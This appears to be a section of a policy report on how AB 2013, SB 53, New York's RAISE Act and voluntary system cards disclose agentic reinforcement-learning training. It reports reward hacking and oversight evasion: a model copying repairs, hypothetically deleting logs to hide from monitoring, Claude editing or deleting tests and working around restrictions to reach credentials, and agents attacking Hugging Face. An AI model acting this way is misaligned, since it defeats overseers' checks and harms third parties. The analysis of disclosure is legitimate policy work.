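OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 270 words long and covers every generative system that the company offers in the state. It lists information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its sources, along with synthetic data. As in OpenAI's EU summary, the trainers' work could have been used for either imitation or reinforcement learning. OpenAI writes that the data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world", which at most describes pre-training. It says that it processes its datasets, which total trillions of tokens, "to improve the performance and accuracy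 of our models". The summary gives no information about reinforcement learning, and OpenAI refers anyone who wants more detail to its system cards, which AB 2013 doesn't govern.

Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the items in order. Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that it lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. As in Anthropic's EU summary, only the preference data hints at reinforcement learning, and the document has no separate category for tasks, environments or tool use.

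Johnston, who suspects that a chatbot wrote the document, also found parts of it inaccurate or missing. Anthropic puts its datasets at "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. In its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens. If the published total can be that far off, the document is a poor source for the amount of agentic training, which involves relatively few tokens.

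Anthropic does describe reinforcement learning in a separate notice about personal data. The "reinforcement learning feedback loop" it describes there is preference training with human reviewers. The account is accurate but incomplete, and a reader would picture a chatbot being graded on how it behaves in conversation. Anthropic also states in the notice that it may receive pages containing personal data from web search providers while "developing or delivering" search features. That might refer to a model practising with a search tool, or to ordinary product testing.

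Google published one brief statement for all its generative services, from search to YouTube. In the part that Shen, Liu and colleagues quote, Google says its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, answers the law's items on a set of help pages. On one of them, *How was your training data acquired?*, it says that specialists "create data to improve specific capabilities" and that its synthetic data came from "both internal and third-party models". QuillBot therefore discloses a little more than OpenAI, since it reveals that it trained on other companies' model outputs, but it is no clearer about how it used its specialists' work in training.

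Developers could have disclosed more under the law's current items. OpenAI and Google also used one text for many systems, although the duty arises each time a developer releases a system or a substantial modification. Readers therefore can't compare disclosures for two versions of a coding agent to see what changed between them, such as an added month of sandbox practice.

### Enforcement without a penalty

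AB 2013 does not set a penalty or name an enforcer. The Assembly committee's analysis expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and so lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. Popular AI reports that the state Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, noted in January that the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement.

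If the state does act, omissions will be the easiest violations to prove. Johnston, for example, could not find the dates on which Anthropic first used its datasets in either the California document or the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest public model. To learn about reinforcement learning, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that rollouts are data, and then that "data from human trainers" is too high-level a description of everything that happens after pre-training. That would be difficult because the drafters removed the word "description" from the statute.

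Errors would also be hard to catch. Shen, Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can't confirm such a disclosure by querying the model, so complaints may have to come from data workers and vendors who know the disclosure is wrong. For agentic training, those would be the programmers who wrote the scoring guides and the startups that sold the environments, and they would first have to decide that the omission broke the law.

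### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Goodwin (2026), xAI asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently bar the state from enforcing it.

One of xAI's claims is that AB 2013 violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. xAI's complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), describes its datasets and their use as "valuable precisely because they are not public". Sokhansanj explains that such a claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it developed the information. xAI's claim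 is helped by the fact that AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed, but weakened by the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without apparent difficulty.

The other main claim is under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The outcome depends largely on how strictly a court reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Courts apply the less demanding intermediate scrutiny to much regulation of commercial speech. They are more lenient still, under the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information". xAI argues for strict scrutiny and says *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or accompany the offer of a sale. It also argues that the law is too vague.

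California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from. It says the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to reveal.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction against AB 2013. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also wrote that xAI had "demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on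 the merits". That was not enough for a preliminary injunction, but Bernal did not hold that the law is constitutional. He later paused the case while xAI appealed.

Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* that xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, describes the institute's brief on the other side, which argued that transparency laws can break up large companies' monopoly on information about their own systems. The judges heard argument on 18 November. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand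 information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

xAI has meanwhile published a California summary of its own, which names only broad groups of data. It also publishes summaries under the EU template, including xAI's August 2026 entry for Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. The EU form calls for more detail than anything California has insisted on so far, which makes it harder to believe that the California summary would destroy the company's secrets.

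### What the case implies for a law on training methods

If a state required developers to answer the four questions in public, the property claim would probably become stronger. A scoring rule or a list of environments is the kind of specific, closely held information that Bernal found missing from xAI's argument, and Barber and Denain's interviewees treat their choice of environments as confidential. Legislators could lower the risk by covering only models released after the law passed, so that no developer could claim to have expected secrecy. They could also let developers withhold trade secrets, as California's later law, SB 53, does.

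A trade-secret claim is weaker when the disclosure question is broader. NVIDIA and Cursor have both published the tools their models used in training, and Cursor has also described its rewards. A competitor would therefore have difficulty showing that an answer as general as "yes, with a shell and a file editor" is a valuable secret.

In a compelled-speech challenge, whether a developer used reinforcement learning, what share of compute went to it, and what scoring rule it used would be facts of much the same kind as the number of data points, which AB 2013 already requires developers to disclose. A requirement to explain what goals the training might have given the model would be different, because developers disagree about that and a court could well find it controversial. The state would also need a suitable reason for requiring disclosure. California defends AB 2013 as help for consumers,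 and that reason would extend fairly naturally to agentic training, since a customer buying a coding agent has an interest in knowing that its training rewarded only passing tests. A state that relied on preventing catastrophe instead would have to explain how publishing this information reduces the danger.

AB 2013 requires a summary "including, but not limited to" twelve listed items, and that open-ended wording makes Forrest's question awkward for the state. A requirement to answer four fixed questions would be easier to defend.

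Sokhansanj expects that a Ninth Circuit ruling accepting xAI's view of the First Amendment would also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and possibly ordinary financial and environmental disclosures. A win for California would settle less, because the appeal concerns only temporary relief and the underlying claims would go back to Bernal.

### The four questions

AB 2013 does not require a developer to say whether it used reinforcement learning. Anthropic comes closer to disclosing this than OpenAI or QuillBot, with its mention of "human preference data", which suggests training for chat.

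Item 2 covers the purpose of a developer's datasets, so a developer could use it to disclose that its training tasks took many steps and involved tools. OpenAI's answer to this item could also describe a model that had never used a tool.

The reward could appear only under item 4, as a type of label. If the developer paid people to score attempts, it would satisfy the item by writing "human ratings", without saying what the raters looked for.

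Item 3 would help show how much agentic training a model had if developers counted rollouts or tasks separately. They may instead count tokens across all their data, and "trillions" would be accurate both for a model that practiced software tasks for a month and for one that never did.

Developers must make their disclosures public before a system goes on sale, and this duty applies to small companies that fine-tune open models as well as to OpenAI. Neither the EU template nor the rescinded federal rules covered such small companies.

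## Frontier transparency laws in California and New York

AB 2013 requires even small companies to describe their training data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of the largest models, and they deal with how a developer looks for catastrophic risk, what it finds, and what it does when something goes wrong. Neither law requires a developer to describe its training, so a reader may find out that a model can work for hours without help but not how it was trained to do so.

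### How California counts reinforcement learning

Governor Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

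The legislature counted the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", settling a question that the Commerce Department had left open in its proposed quarterly rule. Suppose the developer of the spreadsheet-repairing model uses 9.3 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then 8 × 10^24 for agentic RL. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the RL turns it into a frontier model. If a quarter of the RL compute generated rollouts and the developer didn't count it, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25 and the law wouldn't apply. The statute doesn't mention rollouts, but it counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, and a developer can't do reinforcement learning without them.

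A developer this close to the threshold has to know how much compute its RL used, but the statute doesn't require it to publish any compute figures or send them to the state. If a company complies, the public can infer only that some total exceeds 10^26 operations. The compute used in each training stage would most likely come out if a company claimed to be under the threshold and the attorney general disputed it, because the records of each stage would then be evidence.

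California could also change the definitions. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a given model. Requiring developers to publish their compute for each stage would be one way to allow that verification.

SB 53 mostly doesn't cover companies that further train someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that the compute another company used to train the base model doesn't count. If so, a company could download an open model trained with far more compute than the threshold, add a month of agentic RL, and have no duties under the law.

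### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum with the first signature, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments addressed this objection by aligning the Act with SB 53. The amendments replaced almost all of the Act's text.

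The Act is not yet in force and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* give this date. Some coverage in November, including Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), described the law as already taking effect, but only the registration portal had opened, on 10 November. Large developers must register there by the date the Act takes effect.

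New York's final text uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, including the rule that RL compute counts toward the compute threshold. Amendments removed the original bill's second threshold of $100 million in compute costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The remaining differences between the two laws are mostly procedural.

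| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts |
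| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Whistleblower protection | For some employees | None in the Act |
| Registration | None | Statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| New reporting duties | Need new legislation | The state office may add them by regulation |
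| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The power to add duties by regulation matters most for agentic training. The office that runs the law, part of the Department of Financial Services, may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would "facilitate safety and transparency". The Act's examples are information gathered after an incident, plans and protocols, and copies of the frameworks. A rule requiring developers to answer the four questions would go further than any of these, and a company might argue that it went beyond the Act's purpose, although the list is open-ended.

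The registration statement may offer an easier route to disclosure. It must contain "all the information required by the office", and a large developer may not develop a frontier model in New York without a current statement. A developer must renew the statement after any material change in what it reported. If the office required developers to report their training methods, a large new programme of agentic RL would require a new filing. The Act itself currently requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

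New York's AI oversight office is small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September and Hochul's suggestion that the state might require a "kill switch". According to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, a new research centre at the state university's Binghamton campus will help the office review companies' frameworks. That would give someone with technical knowledge a reason to ask what a framework leaves out.

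### The published framework

Both laws require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The last two apply most clearly to agents that work alone.

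The framework's ten subjects include the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. They do not include training. The developer of the spreadsheet-repairing model could set a threshold such as "completes a week of software engineering without help", explain how it tests for that, and never mention the sandbox where the model learned to do it.

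Training could come up in two of the ten subjects. One is safeguards, if the developer counts its blocking of the git commands as a safeguard. The other is the developer's rule for deciding when it has modified a model enough to need a new public report. For example, the developer could count any further reinforcement learning (RL) above 5% of the original compute as a substantial modification. Each later report on a modified model would then suggest a large amount of RL. But the developer could instead base its rule on test scores, which would reveal nothing about training.

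The state can fine a company for breaking any commitment in its own framework. If a developer promised to inspect a sample of rollouts for cheating before every release, the attorney general could ask for proof that it had. Detailed promises are therefore useful to outsiders, but the risk of a fine also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's website and a way to contact it. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

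For the spreadsheet-repairing model, a large developer might write the following, which is invented:

> We tested whether the model could carry out a cyberattack or evade our control without human help. It completed most of our long software tasks unaided. It did not try to disable monitoring in any test. An outside evaluator repeated a third of the tests. We judge that the model is below our threshold for catastrophic risk.

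This would probably comply. Customers would learn that the model can work alone for long stretches, which is useful, but not about the hidden tests or the month of RL. Every sentence could also be true of a model that had learned only by copying transcripts from a stronger one.

Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A dispute over such a statement could involve training. For example, if a developer wrote that its model "reliably leaves monitoring alone" after its engineers had watched it learn during RL to edit its own logs, the rollouts would show that the statement was misleading. If a developer says nothing about training, there is no statement about it to test.

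### A model that stays inside the company

If a developer gives a model only to its own engineers, neither law requires a transparency report, because both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. But the developer's framework must still cover the model, including the decision to use it extensively inside the company and the risk that it will get around oversight.

A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services. This goes further than the EU rules, under which a company can dispute whether a purely internal model needs a safety report. A hypothetical summary might read: "Since August our engineers have used an unreleased model to write and repair code. It often works for several hours without supervision. We tested whether it could alter its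 own monitoring and found no attempts." Officials would learn of an autonomous system unknown to the public.

The official would have trouble learning more. SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment and gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the full version or ask how the company trained the model. The AI Office in Brussels can do both under Article 91. A developer that had assessed the risk of internal use only once would also have little new to summarise three months later.

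The duty to send summaries also starts late, because it concerns internal "use", which neither law defines. While the model is still being trained on bug reports in a sandbox, the company can argue that nobody is using it yet. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development, but the duty to send summaries covers only internal use. The month of agentic training would therefore probably go unreported until the company's engineers started using the model.

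New York's text is slightly stronger because the office must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one and may share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. SB 53 allows California's officials to forward reports of incidents and employees' concerns, but doesn't mention forwarding the summaries. Both states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws, so outsiders can't check what the companies have filed in California during 2026.

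### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", and both states define four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

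The coding model cheated by looking up an official repair in the project's history, but the developer would have nothing to report. The answer would be less clear if the model had then deleted its command history to hide this from a monitoring program. That looks like a deceptive technique against the developer, and it would have happened in training, outside any test designed to provoke it. The developer would still have to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of a disaster, and it could reasonably conclude that hiding a copied answer did not.

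If the developer did report, the form would cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. That statement could easily reveal RL, for example by saying that "during reinforcement learning on software tasks, the model deleted its logs." But the developer doesn't have to explain the cause. Signatories to the EU Code must provide a root cause analysis, which might trace the incident to the scoring rule. New York's office could add a similar requirement, since the Act lists post-incident information as a possible subject for regulation.

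According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law's definition require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which an attack on one company may not cause. The fourth involves deceiving the developer, but the agents' main victim was another company. Pho adds that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his broader earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

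New York's original text might have covered the attack. In the version the New York State Senate first considered, the list of safety incidents began with a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but hundreds of agents breaking into another company would be strong evidence of that. The 2026 amendments adopted California's list and dropped this trigger, which was the closest either state came to a reporting duty based on a model's agency.

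### Whistleblowers

An employee could tell the state that the company trained its model for a month to pass tests by any means, which no form requires the company to disclose. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who takes concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

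Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. The definition leaves out many of the people who would know most about agentic training. The engineer who wrote the hidden tests probably isn't responsible for assessing the risk of safety incidents. The outside programmers who write scoring guides and the startups that sell environments usually aren't either, and they aren't the developer's employees anyway.

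Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a breach of SB 53. But a company doesn't breach SB 53 by keeping quiet about its reinforcement learning, so an engineer worried about a reward would have to show that the reward creates a danger or that the company has misled people about that danger.

New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so an engineer there would have to look to other laws for protection. In California, the public would see little of an employee's report, because such reports are exempt from the public-records law and the attorney general will publish only an anonymised annual account of them, starting on 1 January 2027.

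### Redactions and penalties

Developers in both states may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A developer that redacted details about its environments would thus have to reveal that it had withheld something, but in practice it would have no reason to write the passage at all. The permission to redact applies only to published documents, so it does not cover the internal-use summaries.

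In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would face no civil penalty under these provisions. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the largest developers. New York also charges $1,000 a day for failing to file the registration statement or to correct false information in it.

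### What came out in 2026

The most informative disclosures about agents in California this year came from an investigation. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and announced a subpoena in early October. The state sued on 16 November.

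The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This exposes a weakness in any incident-reporting rule, because the deadline in both states starts only when the developer finds out.

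The complaint also alleges that, during experiments and training, OpenAI knowingly leaves out or removes safeguards that it gives its public models. The complaint's introduction doesn't specify what the training rewarded.

According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the suit also claims that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that every major lab had identified the same problem.

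If the 80 events are real, SB 53 probably didn't require most of them to appear in any public document. The state learned of them through subpoenas. The lawsuit could reveal more, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant records from the other. The state would have good reason to request the environments, scoring rules and rollouts to argue that the attack was foreseeable, and some of that material might be presented in open court.

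According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The first official account of the incident reports filed in California, anonymised and aggregated, is due on 1 January 2027. SB 53 doesn't require it to cover the internal-use summaries. New York's equivalent is due a year later and may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

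New York is still preparing to enforce its new RAISE Act. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Federal efforts to override the states

The federal government has tried to discourage laws like these. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order aims to avoid "50 discordant State" standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested in September 2025 that it might use its powers to override state AI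 laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

A president can't override a state statute by executive order. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. According to 張, Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems by early November 2026. The pending Ninth Circuit ruling on AB 2013 could also weaken both frontier laws. States have continued to legislate, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California and New York laws.

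Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a company that follows them also complies with state rules. The federal rules needn't require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports, though New York would still get copies.

If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, officials would lose the regular summaries about internal models, and the public would lose its legal right to the risk assessments. For agentic training, the larger loss would be New York's power to ask for more information.

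### Outcomes or training methods?

There is a serious case for leaving training out of such laws. Harm comes from what a model does, and an agent trained by imitation can be as dangerous as one trained by RL. Training methods also change faster than statutes. A 2024 rule written around reinforcement learning from human feedback, the Commerce Department's example, would have missed the sandboxes that mattered two years later. A law based on capabilities and incidents doesn't become outdated in the same way.

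*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on related grounds. It argues that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while the state checks their claims. Because acting too early could entrench bad policy and acting too late could leave people exposed, the report favors gathering evidence first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes California as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later rules.

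This is a good argument against telling developers how to train, but a much weaker one against asking them how they trained. A state that wants evidence before it regulates should want to know which tasks developers used to train the most autonomous models, which they already know and could describe in a page. California has also accepted that developers can measure RL compute, since its law's scope depends on it.

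Knowing how a model was rewarded would also improve its evaluations. An official who knew that the spreadsheet-repairing model earned its score only from hidden tests would ask for an evaluation of whether it tampers with tests or hides its shortcuts. Otherwise, the official has to rely on the developer to choose the right evaluations. A law triggered only by outcomes may also apply too late, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

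It is unclear how much an official would learn from a scoring rule beyond what good tests already reveal. Reward hacking often surprises the engineers who wrote the reward, so a regulator reading a description of the reward may not foresee much either. A vague requirement would also produce vague answers, as the EU summaries show. The argument for disclosure is strongest for models that companies use only internally, because customers and outside researchers cannot observe how those models behave. Ziosi and co-authors expect California to face this problem if AI automates AI research, and a coding agent working for its own developer is an early form of such automation.

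California also still has limited ability to verify what companies disclose. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a new proposal to require outside audits, the Assure Act, which would also extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models. An auditor present during development could read the rollouts as the model produced them, which neither state's current law allows anyone outside the company to do.

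### The four questions

Neither law requires a developer to disclose whether it used reinforcement learning. The term appears in both only in the rule for counting compute.

The risk assessments give good indirect evidence that a model can work through many steps with tools. Summaries of these assessments are public for released models, but only state officials see them for internal models. Neither kind of summary shows whether the model learned to use tools this way through agentic training.

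A developer could comply with both laws for years without describing what its training rewarded. That information could still come out through an employee, a lawsuit or an unusually frank incident report.

A developer near the threshold of 10^26 operations must work out how much compute it used for agentic training, because the law counts that compute towards the total. This is the only fact about agentic training it must work out, and it can keep the figure private unless the attorney general disputes its total or New York's office adds a question about it to its form.

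## What developers disclose voluntarily about agentic training

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to publish how it trained a model, and the EU keeps most of what it collects confidential. Some developers voluntarily publish a good deal. NVIDIA has described the tasks, tools and scoring rules behind one of its models, and Anthropic has described how one of its models misbehaved during reinforcement learning (RL). Both companies revealed more about agentic training in these accounts than in their EU summaries.

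Developers mostly disclose details of agentic training in technical reports, which explain how a company built a model, and in system cards, which focus on capabilities and safety tests. A large developer can also use a system card as the transparency report that SB 53 requires, but anything it says there about reinforcement learning is still voluntary.

### NVIDIA's recipe

In its technical report on Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA says it used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Like the method in the spreadsheet example, GRPO scores each attempt against the others at the same task. Each update used 128 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 2,048 rollouts, and the model could generate at most 49,000 tokens at a time. The model went through this training twice, once before and once after its preference training.

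NVIDIA also lists the environments, with the number of tasks in each.

| Environment | Tasks | How an attempt earned its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, mostly science | 135,000 | Correct option |
| Competition mathematics | 121,000 | Correct answer |
| Following instructions | 49,000 | Programmed checks or, for 3,000 tasks, a second model's judgment |
| Competition programming | 22,000 | Up to 50 tests of the code |
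| Questions about long documents | 12,000 | A second model's judgment |
| Structured output | 9,000 | Output in the required format |
| Customer service at a simulated bank | About 1,000 | Database in the correct final state |
| Mock office | 690 | Database in the correct final state |

The last two rows are the agentic ones. At the bank, the model talks to a customer over several turns, asks for what it needs, and uses tools to unblock a credit card or settle a dispute.

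NVIDIA also discloses that when it trained the model to summarise documents in a set format, the reward did not score the content, for simplicity. A correctly formatted summary with the wrong facts could therefore have earned full marks. The laws covered so far probably did not require NVIDIA to disclose this.

The report also shows that Nemotron 3 Nano learned software repair by imitation. NVIDIA fine-tuned it on transcripts of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder fixing real bugs, and on sessions in which Qwen3-Coder and Moonshot's Kimi K2 worked in a computer terminal. None of the RL environments in the table involves repairing a program in a sandbox.

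A reader of NVIDIA's other documents would probably conclude the opposite. NVIDIA lists software engineering among its RL environments in both its EU summary and its white paper on the Nemotron 3 family. The white paper also describes producing rollouts and updating the model in parallel, whereas Nano's training alternated between the two steps. NVIDIA may have been describing the two larger models, which it had not yet released, or the Nano report may be incomplete. Either way, a voluntary account of a model family can hide differences between its models, just as a legal summary can.

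NVIDIA's recipe is least informative about the amount of agentic training. In its account of the method, NVIDIA doesn't state the mix of subjects in each batch or the number of updates. It says it used far more compute for post-training than in the previous generation, but gives no figure. If the 49,000-token limit applied to whole attempts, one update involved at most about 100 million generated tokens. A thousand updates, for example, would then come to at most about 0.4% of the 25 trillion tokens used in pre-training.

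NVIDIA described its training and also released its training software, a collection of environments and many of the RL tasks. In the white paper, it promised to release all the data it had the right to redistribute. Its EU summary doesn't cover scoring, so anyone who wanted to know what behavior the training rewarded would have to rely on the voluntary documents.

### Anthropic's system card

In the "Training data and process" section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model "underwent rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to align it with the company's published values, but doesn't mention RL. The useful information about agentic training comes about 70 pages later, where Anthropic explains how it looked for reward hacking.

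Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes (its word for rollouts) from thousands of environments in the final phase of training. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, wrote the summaries and picked out behaviour that was common, or rare but notable. Various Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. Anthropic also says it automatically screened 15% of its RL transcripts. If both figures describe the same review, the training produced about 10 million rollouts.

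The card includes excerpts from these rollouts, and one is clearly agentic. Claude had built a command-line feature, and the user asked how it worked. While preparing the explanation, Claude noticed a bug in its own code. It considered asking permission, then fixed the bug and added six tests. In another excerpt Claude guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and presented the guess as the result of analysis. Like NVIDIA, Anthropic evidently mixed long tasks with questions that have a single answer.

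Anthropic gives only hints about the reward. It notes that the episode with the unrequested repair "was not rewarded", without explaining why. It also reports that Claude sometimes edited or deleted tests to pass them, tried to satisfy grading criteria it had inferred, or worked around restrictions to reach credentials. A reader can infer that passing tests earned a reward in some environments, but not what else did, or whether a model was ever rewarded after deleting a test.

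Anthropic's EU summary for the same model, dated one day before the card, mentions only prompts and preference data from RL. Adding the four words "thousands of training environments" would have revealed only what Anthropic was about to publish.

### OpenAI's launch material

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026), credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". In a safety overview, OpenAI says it improved the model's alignment partly through its grading during RL. OpenAI's EU summary, dated the day before the launch, doesn't mention RL. Because OpenAI disclosed its use of RL a day later, secrecy can't explain why the summary omits it, though it may explain why OpenAI gave so little detail.

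The launch also revealed training pauses that a form about past training would miss. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It imposed a longer delay on certain larger RL runs for future versions while it set stricter safety and security requirements for their environments.

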